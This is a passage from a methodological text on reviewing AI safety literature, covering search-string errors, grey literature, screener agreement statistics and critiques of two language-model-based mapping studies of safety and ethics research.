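The eight clusters contained 15,197 papers, less than 1% of the 1.9 million papers in clusters that were mostly about AI. The brief estimates the share of relevant papers in two of the reward learning clusters twice, as 81% and 62% in one place and 56% and 59% in another. With either pair of estimates, the total across the eight clusters is between 12,000 and 13,000 relevant papers.

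The largest robustness cluster, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples. Toner and Acharya suggest that the prestige of this topic may have led researchers to neglect related problems. Their search terms could also explain the imbalance. For robustness, they included "adversarial example", "adversarial learning" and "machine learning security" but discarded "distributional shift", which would have made a cluster about hospitals with different scanners harder to find. Balendran and colleagues, who searched for broader words such as "noise", found relatively little work on adversarial attacks.

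Reward learning fitted the idea of AI safety less well. Much of the work aimed to make robots more responsive to individual users, so it would not count as safety research under a definition based on a project's purpose.

The rule that half of a cluster's papers had to be about AI also excluded a cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risk and the future of AI. It contained Amodei and colleagues' 2016 agenda, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Toner and Acharya noticed this cluster and described it in an appendix. They call their study exploratory and expected to have missed other relevant papers scattered through clusters on other subjects, such as ordinary reinforcement learning.

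It is difficult to repeat because CSET updated the map before the brief came out. The original clusters no longer existed, so Toner and Acharya listed the nearest equivalents. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) now publishes the map. According to ETO's *Documentation*, it has nearly 92,000 clusters and groups papers by the similarity of their text as well as by citations. Using text similarity could group papers from communities that rarely cite each other, but it also makes the clusters depend partly on wording again.

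The subject has also changed since the 2022 brief, which had no cluster called "Security and Safety of Language Models". ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* lists that cluster among the 50 fastest growing on the map. The observatory also trained a machine-learning classifier to identify research on trustworthy AI, which ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes as "poorly defined".

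### Grey literature and the multivocal review

A lot of AI safety research is never published in a journal or conference proceedings. Companies publish reports on their own models, and researchers post preprints or discuss new ideas on forums. Even Toner and Acharya took their three areas and search terms from a DeepMind blog post, a web page about a research fellowship and a literature review that they cite as a preprint.

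Software engineers have a similar problem, because programmers often share what they know in blogs and talks. *Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews* (Garousi, Felderer and Mäntylä, 2017) adapts a method from education research, the multivocal review, which is a systematic review that includes grey literature as well as academic papers. The guidelines follow Kitchenham's stages but add rules for finding and judging the less formal sources.

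The team first answers seven questions about whether to include grey literature, such as whether the academic evidence is thin, whether context matters and whether practitioners have written a lot about the topic. A single "yes" suggests including it. Garousi and colleagues concede that context matters for almost every software engineering topic, so teams in that field will rarely answer "no" to all seven. They still advise against using grey literature for mature academic subjects that practitioners seldom discuss, such as the mathematics of formal methods.

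A team can find sources by using a web search engine, searching specialized websites, contacting people or following links. Blog posts often have no formal references, so links partly replace citations. Some online tools list the pages that link to a given page. A team reviewing AI safety might search the websites of the main AI companies and government institutes, a preprint server and the forums where safety researchers post.

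Web searches return far too much to screen. Garousi and colleagues' own review of when to automate software tests had 1,330,000 results on Google. They suggest three ways to decide when to stop:

- **Saturation:** new sources no longer add new ideas.
- **Limited effort:** the team reads a fixed number of results.
- **Exhaustion:** the team extracts all the evidence there is.

The testing review's team read the first 100 results and continued only if the last page still had something relevant. Another team stopped at 230 because the rest were mostly job advertisements. Stopping at saturation, when further results add little new, suits a review that collects ideas or arguments, but it can't be used to count how many papers discuss each topic.

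### Judging informal sources

Garousi and colleagues offer a checklist for grey literature, scored out of 20. It covers the author's expertise, the method, objectivity, the date, links to related work, novelty and impact. The last point depends on the type of source. White papers and government reports get the full point, videos and news articles get half, and blog posts and tweets get none. A team might include any source that scores at least 10.

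The checklist makes reviewers give reasons for their choices, but the threshold for passing is low. Garousi and colleagues tried it on five sources, including a blog post and a student thesis, and all five passed, with scores from 12 to 19. A company's white paper on the safety of its own model would lose one point for a vested interest and could still score 19. Reviewers of AI safety research should probably record conflicts of interest separately and check whether their conclusions change when they exclude sources with such conflicts.

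Few reviewers have used methods this explicit. In *Grey Literature in Software Engineering*, Kamei, Wiese and colleagues (2021) examined 446 reviews published between 2011 and 2018. Of these, 126 had used or searched for grey literature. Of those 126, only 14 had specific criteria for searching it and only seven had additional criteria for judging its quality. About half of the links to grey sources no longer worked, so a team should save a dated copy of everything it includes.

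A careful search can also find nothing. Schneider, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Secure AI-based Systems*, looked for advice on how to fit AI components securely into larger software systems. With help from security researchers, they listed 20 organizations, such as the US standards agency NIST and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. They selected 42 documents, and none contained the advice they wanted. They call this worrying, but their list included no major AI developer, so the result is weak evidence of what those companies publish. Their exclusion criteria also rejected anything not published in a journal, conference or book. Applied literally, that rule would have excluded nearly all the grey documents, whatever they contained.

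### Whether to include grey literature

Grey literature is often more recent than published research and can include results that journals rejected or that nobody submitted. Leaving it out can remove evidence that directly addresses a review's question. In Wohlin's test, requiring peer review excluded a technical report that compared web companies' own cost models with models based on several companies' data, which was almost exactly the review's subject.

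However, informal sources often describe their methods poorly, and those a team can find may not be representative. An AI company can publish its encouraging results and withhold the rest, so adding company reports might increase publication bias instead of reducing it. Garousi and colleagues also found almost no controlled experiments in software engineers' grey literature. This objection is weaker in AI safety, where many preprints report experiments in as much detail as a conference paper, but it still applies to most forum posts.

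The same study may appear as a blog post, a preprint and a conference paper. Reviewers should count it once, normally using the peer-reviewed version and taking any missing details from the others. Otherwise, a mapping study would overcount research by the groups that publicize their work most.

The term "grey literature" is ambiguous. Some classifications put preprints in the same category as blogs, while the safety-case review kept preprints but excluded "gray literature". A protocol should name the types of source it accepts. For most reviews of AI safety, it makes sense to accept preprints and company reports that describe their methods, and to use forum posts mainly to find other sources or to document an argument that appears nowhere else. Reporting the results with and without the grey sources would show readers how much the conclusion depends on them.

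## Errors in search strings and how much they matter

When a team finds a relevant paper through citations or an expert, it should work out why the database search missed it. The search string may contain an error that stops it from doing what the team intended. The team may have chosen a definition of the subject that excludes the paper and that other people reject. Or the database may not hold the paper. The team can correct an error in the string, but it can only explain its choice of definition, and if the database doesn't hold the paper, it has to look elsewhere.

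*Repeatability of systematic literature reviews* (Kitchenham, Brereton and colleagues, 2011) describes a test in which all three occurred. Two research assistants who were new to systematic reviews separately reviewed studies comparing methods of unit testing, in which programmers test small parts of a program one at a time. Both searched the ACM and IEEE libraries for papers from 1987 to 2005, and their supervisors compared the results with a published expert review.

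One assistant asked about the "effectiveness and efficiency" of testing methods but mistakenly left "efficiency" out of the search string. The assistants also left out regression testing, in which programmers rerun tests after changing a program, though the expert review covered it. This was a choice, because their instructions mentioned only unit testing, and Kitchenham and colleagues concede that regression testing arguably belongs in another category. Three of the expert review's 24 papers were in neither library, which limited what the searches could find.

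The assistants selected 32 papers and agreed on only six. Together they found three of the 21 expert-review papers that the libraries held. Their search strings only partly explain these results, because the assistants had also written their own questions, which differed, and more experienced researchers later rejected 19 of the 29 selected papers that were not in the expert review.

Accidentally leaving "jailbreaking" out of the search string for a review of AI safety is an error. Leaving out studies of biased hiring software because the protocol defines safety as freedom from physical harm is a choice, while missing a forum post because the database covers only journals and conferences is a limitation of the database. A reader who defines safety more broadly may call the missing hiring studies an error, and if the team never wrote down its definition, nobody outside the team can tell whether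 that reader is right.

### Mistakes in medical searches

The best figures on errors come from medicine. Salvador-Oliván and colleagues checked the PubMed searches in 137 reviews published in January 2018 and found errors in 92.7% of them. Some errors are harmless. For example, adding "robustness" to a search that already contains robust* changes nothing. But 107 of the reviews (78.1%) had at least one error that could reduce recall. The searches lacked synonyms in 54.0% of the reviews, variants of a word, such as plurals, in 49.6%, and a suitable subject heading in 21.9%.

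All 137 reviews were free to read and described their PubMed search in enough detail to repeat it. Another 216 reviews had searched PubMed but didn't give enough detail, and their searches may well have been worse. But the sample also contained no Cochrane reviews, which should have fewer errors.

*Errors in search strategies were identified by type and frequency* (Sampson and McGowan, 2006), an older study, found at least one error in 90.5% of the MEDLINE searches it examined from the Cochrane Library of 2002. This total looks similar to the later study's, but the two teams counted different things. Sampson and McGowan did not count missing synonyms, the most common problem in the later study. They found mistakes with AND, OR and NOT in 19.0% of searches, compared with 1.5% in the later study, but missing word variants in only 20.6%, compared with 48.2% on the later study's closest equivalent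 measure. Both studies suggest that most published searches contain a mistake, but they don't establish a typical rate for any one kind of mistake.

Some of these errors may be deliberate choices. Salvador-Oliván and colleagues identified missing synonyms by looking up each concept in MeSH, which lists alternative names. A librarian might have left out one of those names because it was ambiguous and would have returned thousands of irrelevant papers, but the published string would not show whether the omission was deliberate. A 2020 reply to the study also defended redundant terms as useful.

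The study also did not measure how many papers each review lost. Salvador-Oliván and colleagues compared the number of results from selected faulty lines and their corrected versions, but correcting whole searches would have required knowing exactly what each team was looking for. The same study would be harder for AI safety, which has no equivalent of MeSH for deciding which synonyms a search should contain.

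### The same mistakes in an AI safety search

The table below uses invented searches on AI safety to illustrate the types of error found in the medical reviews. Each percentage is the share of the 137 medical reviews with that type of error. In PubMed, [tiab] searches for a term in titles and abstracts, and [mesh] searches for it in the subject headings.

| Error | Medical reviews | Faulty line | Corrected line | Effect on the results |
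|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing synonym | 54.0% | `interpretab*` | `interpretab* OR explainab* OR transparen*` | Too few papers by ethics researchers |
| Missing or misplaced truncation | 48.2% | `alignment*` | `align*` | Too few papers on "aligning" models |
| Missing subject heading | 21.9% | `"artificial intelligence"[tiab]` | `"artificial intelligence"[tiab] OR "artificial intelligence"[mesh]` | Too few medical papers, because some abstracts name only a technique |
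| Truncation inside quotation marks | 4.4% | `"reward model*"` | `reward model*[tiab]` | Too few papers on "reward models" or "reward modeling" |
| Wrong operator | 1.5% | `jailbreak* AND "red teaming"` | `jailbreak* OR "red teaming"` | Too few papers on attacks, because each must contain both terms |
| Missing brackets | 5.1% | `safety AND robot* OR chatbot*` | `safety AND (robot* OR chatbot*)` | Too many papers on chatbots, including those unrelated to safety |
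| Truncated first word of a phrase | 1.4% | `adversar* example` | `"adversarial example" OR "adversarial examples"` | Too many papers on attacks, including any that mention an adversary and contain "for example" |
| Repeated word variant | 43.8% | `robust* OR robustness` | `robust*` | None |

Some of these lines are wrong only in certain databases. In 2018, an asterisk inside quotation marks had no effect in PubMed, but some other databases allow it. A team can therefore introduce an error by copying a correct string unchanged from one database to another.

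A team will usually notice an error that adds papers. If the brackets are missing, for example, screeners soon come across irrelevant papers, such as studies of retail chatbots. They can't notice an error that removes papers in the same way, because they see only what the search found. This is a good reason to worry more about missing synonyms than about stray operators, even apart from how common missing synonyms are. A second librarian using the PRESS checklist might spot the gap, and a test set might reveal it, but Lagisz and colleagues found that reviewers almost never report having tested their search strings.

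### Repeating a published search

Readers can look for errors in a search if they can run it again. Rethlefsen, Brigham and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible*, tried to repeat the 453 database searches in 100 medical reviews. They counted a search as reproduced if the number of results came within 10% of the original. Only 47 searches (10.4%) met this standard. Only one review had searches that were all properly described and reproduced, and allowing a difference of 50% would have raised that number to two.

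Most of the failures came from poor reporting. The reviews described 146 searches too poorly for anyone to attempt them, and 142 more needed an expert to fill in or repair something, often by guessing the platform. Rethlefsen and colleagues could fairly compare the numbers of results for 88 searches. Of these, 53% came within 10% of the original number, while six were off by more than 1,000%.

Software engineers do better at printing their search strings. Krüger, Lausberger and colleagues (2020), in *Search. Review. Repeat?*, examined 289 computer science reviews from 2015 and 2016. Of the 278 that used a database search, 245 (88%) gave the complete string, 18 gave only keywords and 15 gave neither. But few printed the versions they had adapted for each database, where errors in asterisks or brackets are most likely.

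Even a complete string may not return the same papers twice. Krüger and colleagues ran up to five strings a day for about a month in four digital libraries, using the libraries' websites and, where possible, their APIs. ScienceDirect gave consistent results. At Springer, the website and the API never returned the same list, and on the first day only about half of the papers appeared in both. In IEEE Xplore, the API results for one string lost 264 papers and gained 44 others on a single day, then changed back the next day.

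Krüger and colleagues also found that copying a string from a PDF could change the results at IEEE and Springer, because the copied characters were encoded differently from typed ones. These tests date from 2016, and the libraries may have fixed the faults since. A reviewer of AI safety research who uses the same libraries can easily check by typing the string by hand, running it on two different days and comparing the results.

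A search that others can repeat may still be a bad one. Of the 16 searches that Rethlefsen and colleagues classed as fully reproducible, ten contained errors. If a team misspells "interpretability", everyone who copies the string will get the same poor results. Rethlefsen and colleagues compared only the number of results, so a search could also be classed as reproducible even if repeating it found different papers.

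### Missed papers and treatment effects

Missing papers matter little if they would have left a review's conclusion unchanged, and some evidence from medicine suggests that they often would. Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues (2018), in *Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches*, randomly selected 60 Cochrane reviews of treatments and repeated their searches using 14 shorter methods. These methods covered one or more of three databases (MEDLINE, Embase and CENTRAL), with or without a check of reference lists. When a shorter search missed studies included in the original review, the researchers recalculated the meta-analysis and asked Cochrane authors whether their conclusions would change.

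Searching two databases, or one database plus reference lists, usually led to a conclusion in the same direction as the full search. That is reassuring if the question is whether a drug helps or harms, although the conclusion may be less certain even when its direction is the same.

Ewald, Klerings and colleagues (2020), in *Abbreviated and comprehensive literature searches led to identical or very similar effect estimates*, examined effect sizes in 47 Cochrane reviews. Depending on how the search was abbreviated, 34% to 79% of the estimates stayed exactly the same. The typical meta-analysis contained only six trials, so missing even one could change the result.

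*Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) seems similarly reassuring. Two information specialists repeated the searches from ten reviews, and about half of the 43 searches they could compare differed from the original by more than 10%. Other researchers then repeated one meta-analysis from each review. After the team corrected its own mistakes, five of the ten results still differed by more than 10% in the estimate or the width of its confidence interval, but none changed direction or statistical significance in the main analysis.

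However, the second half of that study doesn't test the first, because the researchers calculated their results from papers the original reviews had already found, not from the repeated searches. If an original search had missed an important trial, they would have missed it too. Hamilton and colleagues also cite a less reassuring study of eight reviews of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome. Those reviews had overlooked 22 eligible trials, wrongly included 35 and made 80 mistakes in copying data. Correcting these errors reversed the statistical significance of four of the 16 meta-analyses, though it is impossible to say how much of the change came from the overlooked trials.

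The studies of shortcuts have a different weakness as evidence about faulty strings. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues and Ewald and colleagues tested what happens when a team deliberately searches fewer databases. A trial missing from one database often appears in another, and its absence probably has little to do with its wording. A search string that lacks a synonym instead excludes papers because of their wording, in every database at once, and can miss most of one research community's work.

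### Missed papers and counts

A meta-analysis can tolerate missing studies because it reports an average. If all the studies are the same size, the mistake in the average is:

**Share of studies missed × (average of the studies found − average of the studies missed)**

Suppose a search finds 80% of the trials of a drug, and these show an average drop in blood pressure of 10 points. If the missing trials show an average drop of 8, the average across all the trials is 9.6, so the review is wrong by 0.4 points. The review would have no error if the missing trials also averaged 10.

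Mapping studies report counts, and every missing paper makes a count too low. Reviewers are usually more interested in how the papers divide among topics, and those shares can survive a poor search if it misses the same proportion of every topic. Otherwise:

**Reported share = true share × (recall for that topic ÷ overall recall)**

Suppose researchers have published 100 papers on robustness to attack and 100 on robustness to distribution shift. The search string includes all the usual terms for attacks but only a few for distribution shift, so it finds 90 papers on the first topic and 45 on the second. Overall recall is 67.5%. The reported share for attacks is 50% × (90% ÷ 67.5%), or 67%, so the review shows twice as much research on attacks as on distribution shift. A funder might then move money to distribution shift, even though the search string caused the entire imbalance.

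The evidence from real mapping studies is limited and mixed. Kitchenham and colleagues mention an earlier comparison of two reviews of the same question, one using a narrow manual search and the other a broad database search. The results barely differed, perhaps because this was a mapping study and the publication trends stayed much the same. Missing papers should generally have little effect on trends. If a search finds 60% of the papers from every year, the trend line will be too low but have the right shape. An AI safety search is less likely to miss the same share of papers each year, because the field's vocabulary changes. A string written around "language models" will find a smaller share of older papers.

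Krüger and colleagues summarize a less encouraging comparison by Badampudi and others, who also studied mapping. A database search found 45.9% of the relevant papers and citation searching found 83%. Only five of the 15 conclusions compared were the same for both sets of papers, and only citation searching found studies that contradicted each other. In Jalali and Wohlin's comparison, both methods found the same 27 papers, the database search alone found another 26, and citation searching alone found another 15. The two methods showed similar patterns, though each missed some important papers.

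Claims that nobody has studied something are the least secure, since a single missed paper can refute one. Assistants working for Kitchenham and colleagues found ten relevant papers that the expert review of unit testing had missed. Eight would have changed its classification, three because they described methods that needed a new category and five because they belonged in categories the review had left empty. Some were as good as the papers in the expert review, so quality doesn't explain their omission. The experts never claimed to have done a systematic review, and a better search might have avoided the problem. But many mapping studies recommend research on whatever their charts show as blank, and a blank can just as easily mean that the relevant papers used a different word.

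Reviews of narrow questions seem to be more reliable. Kitchenham and colleagues contrast their result with a study by MacDonell and others, in which two teams of experienced reviewers addressed the same very specific question and reached similar results. The assistants had a broad subject and no experience, so the two cases probably mark the extremes. "What has been published on AI safety?" is a broad question, so even for an experienced team it is much closer to the assistants' task than to the experts'.

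A mapping team can check whether its search has distorted the shares by measuring recall separately for each topic. In the robustness example, a test set might show that the search found 18 of 20 known papers on attacks but only nine of 20 on distribution shift. If the team can't close the gap by adding the names that the 11 missing papers use to the search string, it could divide each topic's count by its recall. This gives 90 ÷ 0.9 for attacks and 45 ÷ 0.45 for distribution shift, or 100 papers on each. The correction is rough because, even if the 20 papers were a random sample, finding nine of them would be consistent with a recall anywhere from about 23% to 68%, so the true number of papers on distribution shift could be as low as 66 or as high as 195.

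## Deciding which papers belong: human screeners and language models

Screening can distort a review as much as a faulty search. A screener who takes "robustness" to mean resistance to attack will reject papers on distribution shift even if the search found all of them. Medical reviewers guard against this with double screening, in which two people independently apply the eligibility criteria to every record, then discuss any disagreements or ask a third person to decide.

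Having two people screen each paper takes twice the work, so teams in a hurry often use one. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025) cites a randomized trial in which people who screened abstracts alone missed 13% of the relevant studies. A second screener also helps a team find unclear criteria. If two people keep disagreeing about papers on biased hiring software, they probably have different ideas of what "safety" covers, and the team can settle this before screening the rest.

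### Cohen's kappa

The percentage of records on which two screeners agree can be misleading because most records are obviously irrelevant. In this invented example, two people screen 100 abstracts.

| | Second screener includes | Second screener excludes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First screener includes** | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| **First screener excludes** | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| **Total** | 5 | 95 | 100 |

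They agree on 92 abstracts. But if each had picked five abstracts at random, they would still have agreed on about 90.5% of them, because both would have excluded 0.95 × 0.95 of the abstracts and included 0.05 × 0.05. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

**κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

Here, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or 0.16. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the usual scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial and anything higher is almost perfect. If each screener had included half the abstracts and they had still agreed on 92, kappa would have been 0.84.

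Some statisticians regard this sensitivity to lopsided data as a flaw and prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when one answer dominates. In the example, AC1 is 0.91. The low kappa is more useful for screening, because the two people agreed on only one of the nine abstracts that either wanted to keep.

Neither number measures whether the screeners are right. Two screeners who both think that "alignment" covers matching data from different scanners could have a kappa of 1 and still include dozens of irrelevant papers.

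### Active learning

Some teams reduce the work with active learning programs such as ASReview. People screen a few records, and the program uses their decisions to move the records most likely to be relevant to the top of the list. It updates the order after each new decision. *Performance of Two AI Approaches in ASReview Compared With Manual Screening* tested ASReview on a scoping review of dementia care and published all the records and decisions so that others can repeat the test.

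Active learning saves time only if the team stops before the end of the list, but it is hard to know when to stop. Suppose a team has screened 1,500 of 5,000 records, then screens another 100 and finds nothing relevant. If 15 relevant papers were scattered at random among the 3,500 records left after the first 1,500, a batch of 100 would still contain none of them about 65% of the time.

Ambiguous terms make early stopping riskier. If the first papers marked relevant all discuss "alignment" in language models, the program will favor similar abstracts, and papers on machine ethics may end up near the bottom of its ranking. A team can reduce this risk by starting with papers from several research communities and screening a random sample of the remaining records before it stops.

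### What the guidance asks of reviewers

Flemyng and colleagues set out the joint position of four organizations that publish systematic reviews: Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. All four support a set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). More than 30 people wrote the recommendations after a survey with 164 responses, according to a presentation on the National Academies website.

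Reviewers may use AI if they can show that it won't make the review less rigorous or trustworthy. People must oversee it, and the reviewers remain responsible for the result. If AI makes or suggests a judgment, such as whether a study is eligible, the review should report:

- the tool's name and version, and the date of use
- what the tool did, and at which stage
- evidence that it works well enough for this particular review
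- any interest the reviewers have in the tool, and who funded it
- its limitations and possible biases.

Reviewers should plan this in the protocol and, where practical, publish their prompts and the tool's outputs. They don't usually need to report using AI only to correct spelling. Flemyng and colleagues also suggest that a team with only one human screener could use AI as the second screener.

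The statement sets no minimum recall but asks reviewers to consider how much error the review's users could tolerate, and to test a tool on their own records if they are unsure. Such a test matters for AI safety because a tool that works well on drug trials may never have had to distinguish value alignment from domain alignment. Cochrane is now evaluating AI tools on its own reviews. Knowledgespeak, a publishing news service, reports that the study will compare the tools with two human screeners in about 15 review updates. The results should help medical reviewers but may be of little use in a field with less settled vocabulary.

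### Keywords followed by a language model

The largest studies of AI safety research go beyond this guidance and leave most decisions about individual papers to a language model. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They took 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of the two fields, and 11,831 papers matched at least one. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the title and abstract of each match and kept the 6,442 whose main contribution it classified as AI safety or AI ethics.

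Some of the keywords were very broad. The safety list included "testing" and "validation", which many machine-learning researchers use when describing any experiment. The ethics list included "copyright" and "transparency".

Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 75 known safety papers, 75 known ethics papers and 75 unrelated papers from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The safety keywords matched 90.67% of the safety papers (68 of 75), and the ethics keywords matched 80% of the ethics papers. The known papers came from the surveys that had supplied the keywords, so these figures probably overstate recall.

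The false positive rates were 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics, which would correspond to 31 and 42 of the 75 unrelated papers, or to 62 and 84 of 150 if papers from the other community also counted as mistakes. Either way, the rates are hard to reconcile with the main study, in which only 12.8% of all NeurIPS papers matched any keyword and 9.5% of the final papers matched both lists. The test may have matched keywords more loosely.

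A false positive rate of 41.3% is the share of irrelevant papers that match the keywords, not the share of matches that are irrelevant. Irrelevant papers usually far outnumber relevant ones. If 500 of 10,000 papers were about safety, keywords with these rates would find 453 of them along with about 3,900 others, for a precision of roughly 10%. Such low precision is a good reason to add a second filter.

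The share of matches that Gemini kept varied greatly between conferences.

| Source | Papers | Matched a keyword | Kept by the model | Share of matches kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL Anthology (language processing) | 52,604 | 6,174 | 2,156 | 35% |
| NeurIPS (machine learning) | 15,407 | 1,970 | 1,038 | 53% |
| AAAI (AI in general) | 14,137 | 1,022 | 779 | 76% |
| ICML (machine learning) | 7,979 | 449 | 406 | 90% |
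| AIES (ethics and society) | 583 | 560 | 535 | 96% |
| FAccT (fairness and accountability) | 890 | 843 | 814 | 97% |
| SaTML (security and trust) | 130 | 115 | 112 | 97% |
| ICLR (machine learning) | 10,599 | 613 | 602 | 98% |
| **Total reported** | **102,329** | **11,831** | **6,442** | **54%** |

(The matches for the individual sources add up to 11,746, so at least one of the published figures is slightly wrong.)

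High retention makes sense at FAccT and AIES, where nearly every paper is relevant. Low retention in the ACL Anthology is also plausible, because researchers there often study hate speech or misinformation without studying harm from AI. The figure for ICLR is harder to explain, because ICLR and NeurIPS publish similar research, yet the model kept 98% of the matches from one and 53% from the other. ICLR papers were also less than half as likely as NeurIPS papers to match a keyword. The filters may have worked differently on the two conferences' records. If so, comparing their totals would be unwise.

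Roytburg and Miller checked 120 of the model's decisions by hand, 40 each from ACL, NeurIPS and ICML, but none from ICLR. One human annotator agreed with the model on 109 of them and the other on 113. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the annotators, on 111 examples. But 111 is exactly 92.5% of 120, so the reported figure appears to be simple percentage agreement. If the annotators each kept about half the papers, kappa would be about 0.85, which is still very good.

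### Whether the labels create the divide

After filtering, Roytburg and Miller labeled each paper by its keywords, even though they had also asked Gemini to assign each one to safety or ethics. A paper that matched only safety keywords was "pure" safety, one that matched only ethics keywords was "pure" ethics, and the rest were mixed. They labeled authors by combining their papers' scores, then found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined two safety authors or two ethics authors.

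This method measures vocabulary as well as subject. "Interpretability" was a safety keyword and "transparency" an ethics keyword, so the method could put two teams working on the same problem in different categories because they used different words.

The way authors were labeled is also a problem. When two people write a paper together, its keywords count toward both their scores. By definition, then, a pure safety author cannot have co-written a paper in the collection with a pure ethics author, because the joint paper would have made at least one of them mixed. The published percentages fit a network with only two sides, so the study seems to have assigned each mixed author to the side whose vocabulary that author used more.

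That still favors links within a side. If a coin toss decided each paper's label, there would be no real divide. Yet two authors who each wrote three papers, two of them together, would land on the same side 75% of the time instead of 50%. Authors who wrote all their papers together would always match.

Roytburg and Miller compared their result with two null models, which show what the network would look like by chance. One shuffled the authors' labels and left the links alone. The other kept each author's number of links but changed whom they linked to. Given how many links each side had, about 51% would stay within a side by chance, so the observed 83.1% is clearly higher. But both null models break the connection between an author's label and the papers that author co-wrote, so the coin-toss labels would probably have passed both tests too. A better test would shuffle the papers' labels,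 work out the authors' labels again and see how often co-authors matched. Using Gemini's categories instead of keywords would show how much of the divide depends on vocabulary.

Some of the separation is surely real, since most researchers specialize. But to show that safety and ethics are unusually far apart, the study would need to compare their separation with that between two other specialties of similar size, such as translation and speech recognition.

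The null models also weaken two of the study's other findings. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two sides, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign of fragility. The figure was still 86.4% with shuffled labels, so nearly all of this concentration comes from the shape of the network. They also report that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% by chance. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were that close, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five links of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

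### A narrower definition of safety

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, had a language model read every paper instead of only those that matched a keyword. They argue that AI safety research neglects racism against Black people, and they wanted to measure which harms it covers. They collected 69,290 papers with usable abstracts from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025.

They call their definitions their main design decision. Their safety class covers work that tries to align very capable systems, understand how they work or secure them, so that these systems don't pursue the wrong goals, get misused, escape human control or cause a catastrophe. This definition follows the safety policies of the leading AI developers and is deliberately narrow. They put general work on robustness, uncertainty and explanation in a separate class called reliability.

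The classification had two stages:

1. A cheap model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, assigned each paper to safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. When in doubt, it kept a paper as safety or ethics. This left 8,374 papers, 3,172 of them in safety.
2. A related model read those papers again with a longer prompt that included difficult examples. It judged whether safety or ethics was a side note, one of two equal goals or the main goal, and dropped the side notes. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

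The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), overtaking the number of ethics papers, which was 1,213 that year.

Part of this rise depends on how the rules classify similar work. They class a paper on fooling an image classifier with altered pictures as reliability, but a paper on fooling a chatbot with altered text as safety. As researchers moved from image classifiers to language models, the same kind of work would have shifted into the safety class. The growth is too large for this shift to explain all of it, but a broader definition of safety would have given a higher starting count.

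The definitions also affect what the study found about race. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities, but the rules classify most work on social bias in language models as ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this makes some results true by construction. They treat the number of safety papers that mention race as one of three measures that avoid the problem, but that number is still partly affected, because the rules would usually have classified a paper on racial bias as ethics. Their count of the words that authors use is better evidence. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm in safety terms.

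They also conclude that safety and ethics researchers publish in different places, because only 63 of the safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences. But those conferences are small, and safety papers made up a slightly larger share of the papers there (3.7%) than at the other seven conferences (3.1%).

### A kappa of 0.46

To check the classification, Silva and Oduro gave samples of papers to Gemma 4, a model from another company, with the same prompts. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper after the first stage, with a kappa of 0.89. They agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to stay in the study, but kappa was only 0.46.

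Silva and Oduro attribute the low kappa (0.46) to imbalance. About 77% of the papers passed the second stage, so the models would often have agreed by chance, and Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to imbalance, was 0.79. But imbalance explains only part of the low kappa, which would have been about 0.58 if both models had passed 77% of papers and agreed on 85%. The lower value implies that Gemma passed roughly 90% and was therefore less strict than the other model. With Gemma's decisions, the study might have included about 7,600 safety and ethics papers instead of 6,408.

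One of the researchers read the 34 papers on which the models disagreed at this stage and sided with the original model on 29. This suggests that the model followed its instructions well, but it is weaker evidence that the instructions set the right criteria for including papers, because the same researcher had helped write them. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so any mistakes they shared would have gone unnoticed.

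### Similar totals, different papers

Roytburg and Miller ended up with 6,442 safety and ethics papers, and Silva and Oduro with 6,408. The totals differ by half a percent, but most of the papers appear in only one of the two sets.

In an appendix, Silva and Oduro matched the titles in the two studies. Of Roytburg and Miller's 6,442 papers, 996 came from conferences that Silva and Oduro did not cover and 1,129 had no match. The table shows how Silva and Oduro's first stage classified the other 4,317.

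| Roytburg and Miller's category | Papers matched | Safety | Ethics | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 4.7% | 81.1% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 27.3% | 9.6% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 19.2% | 18.3% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

These percentages imply that the two final collections share at most about 2,600 papers, or 40% of either total. The studies largely agreed on which papers were about ethics. But of the papers that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety or explainability, Silva and Oduro classed only about 580 as safety, and the second stage would have removed some of those.

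Silva and Oduro attribute the difference to the definitions. Roytburg and Miller's prompt included robustness and interpretability in general, while Silva and Oduro classified much of that work as reliability. They say the papers they placed in general machine learning used safety vocabulary in another sense. One example is "conservative" reinforcement learning, in which a system avoids relying on actions that its data barely cover.

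A funder looking for neglected topics in AI safety could reach quite different conclusions depending on which study's collection they used, even though a reader who saw only the totals might think the studies confirmed each other.

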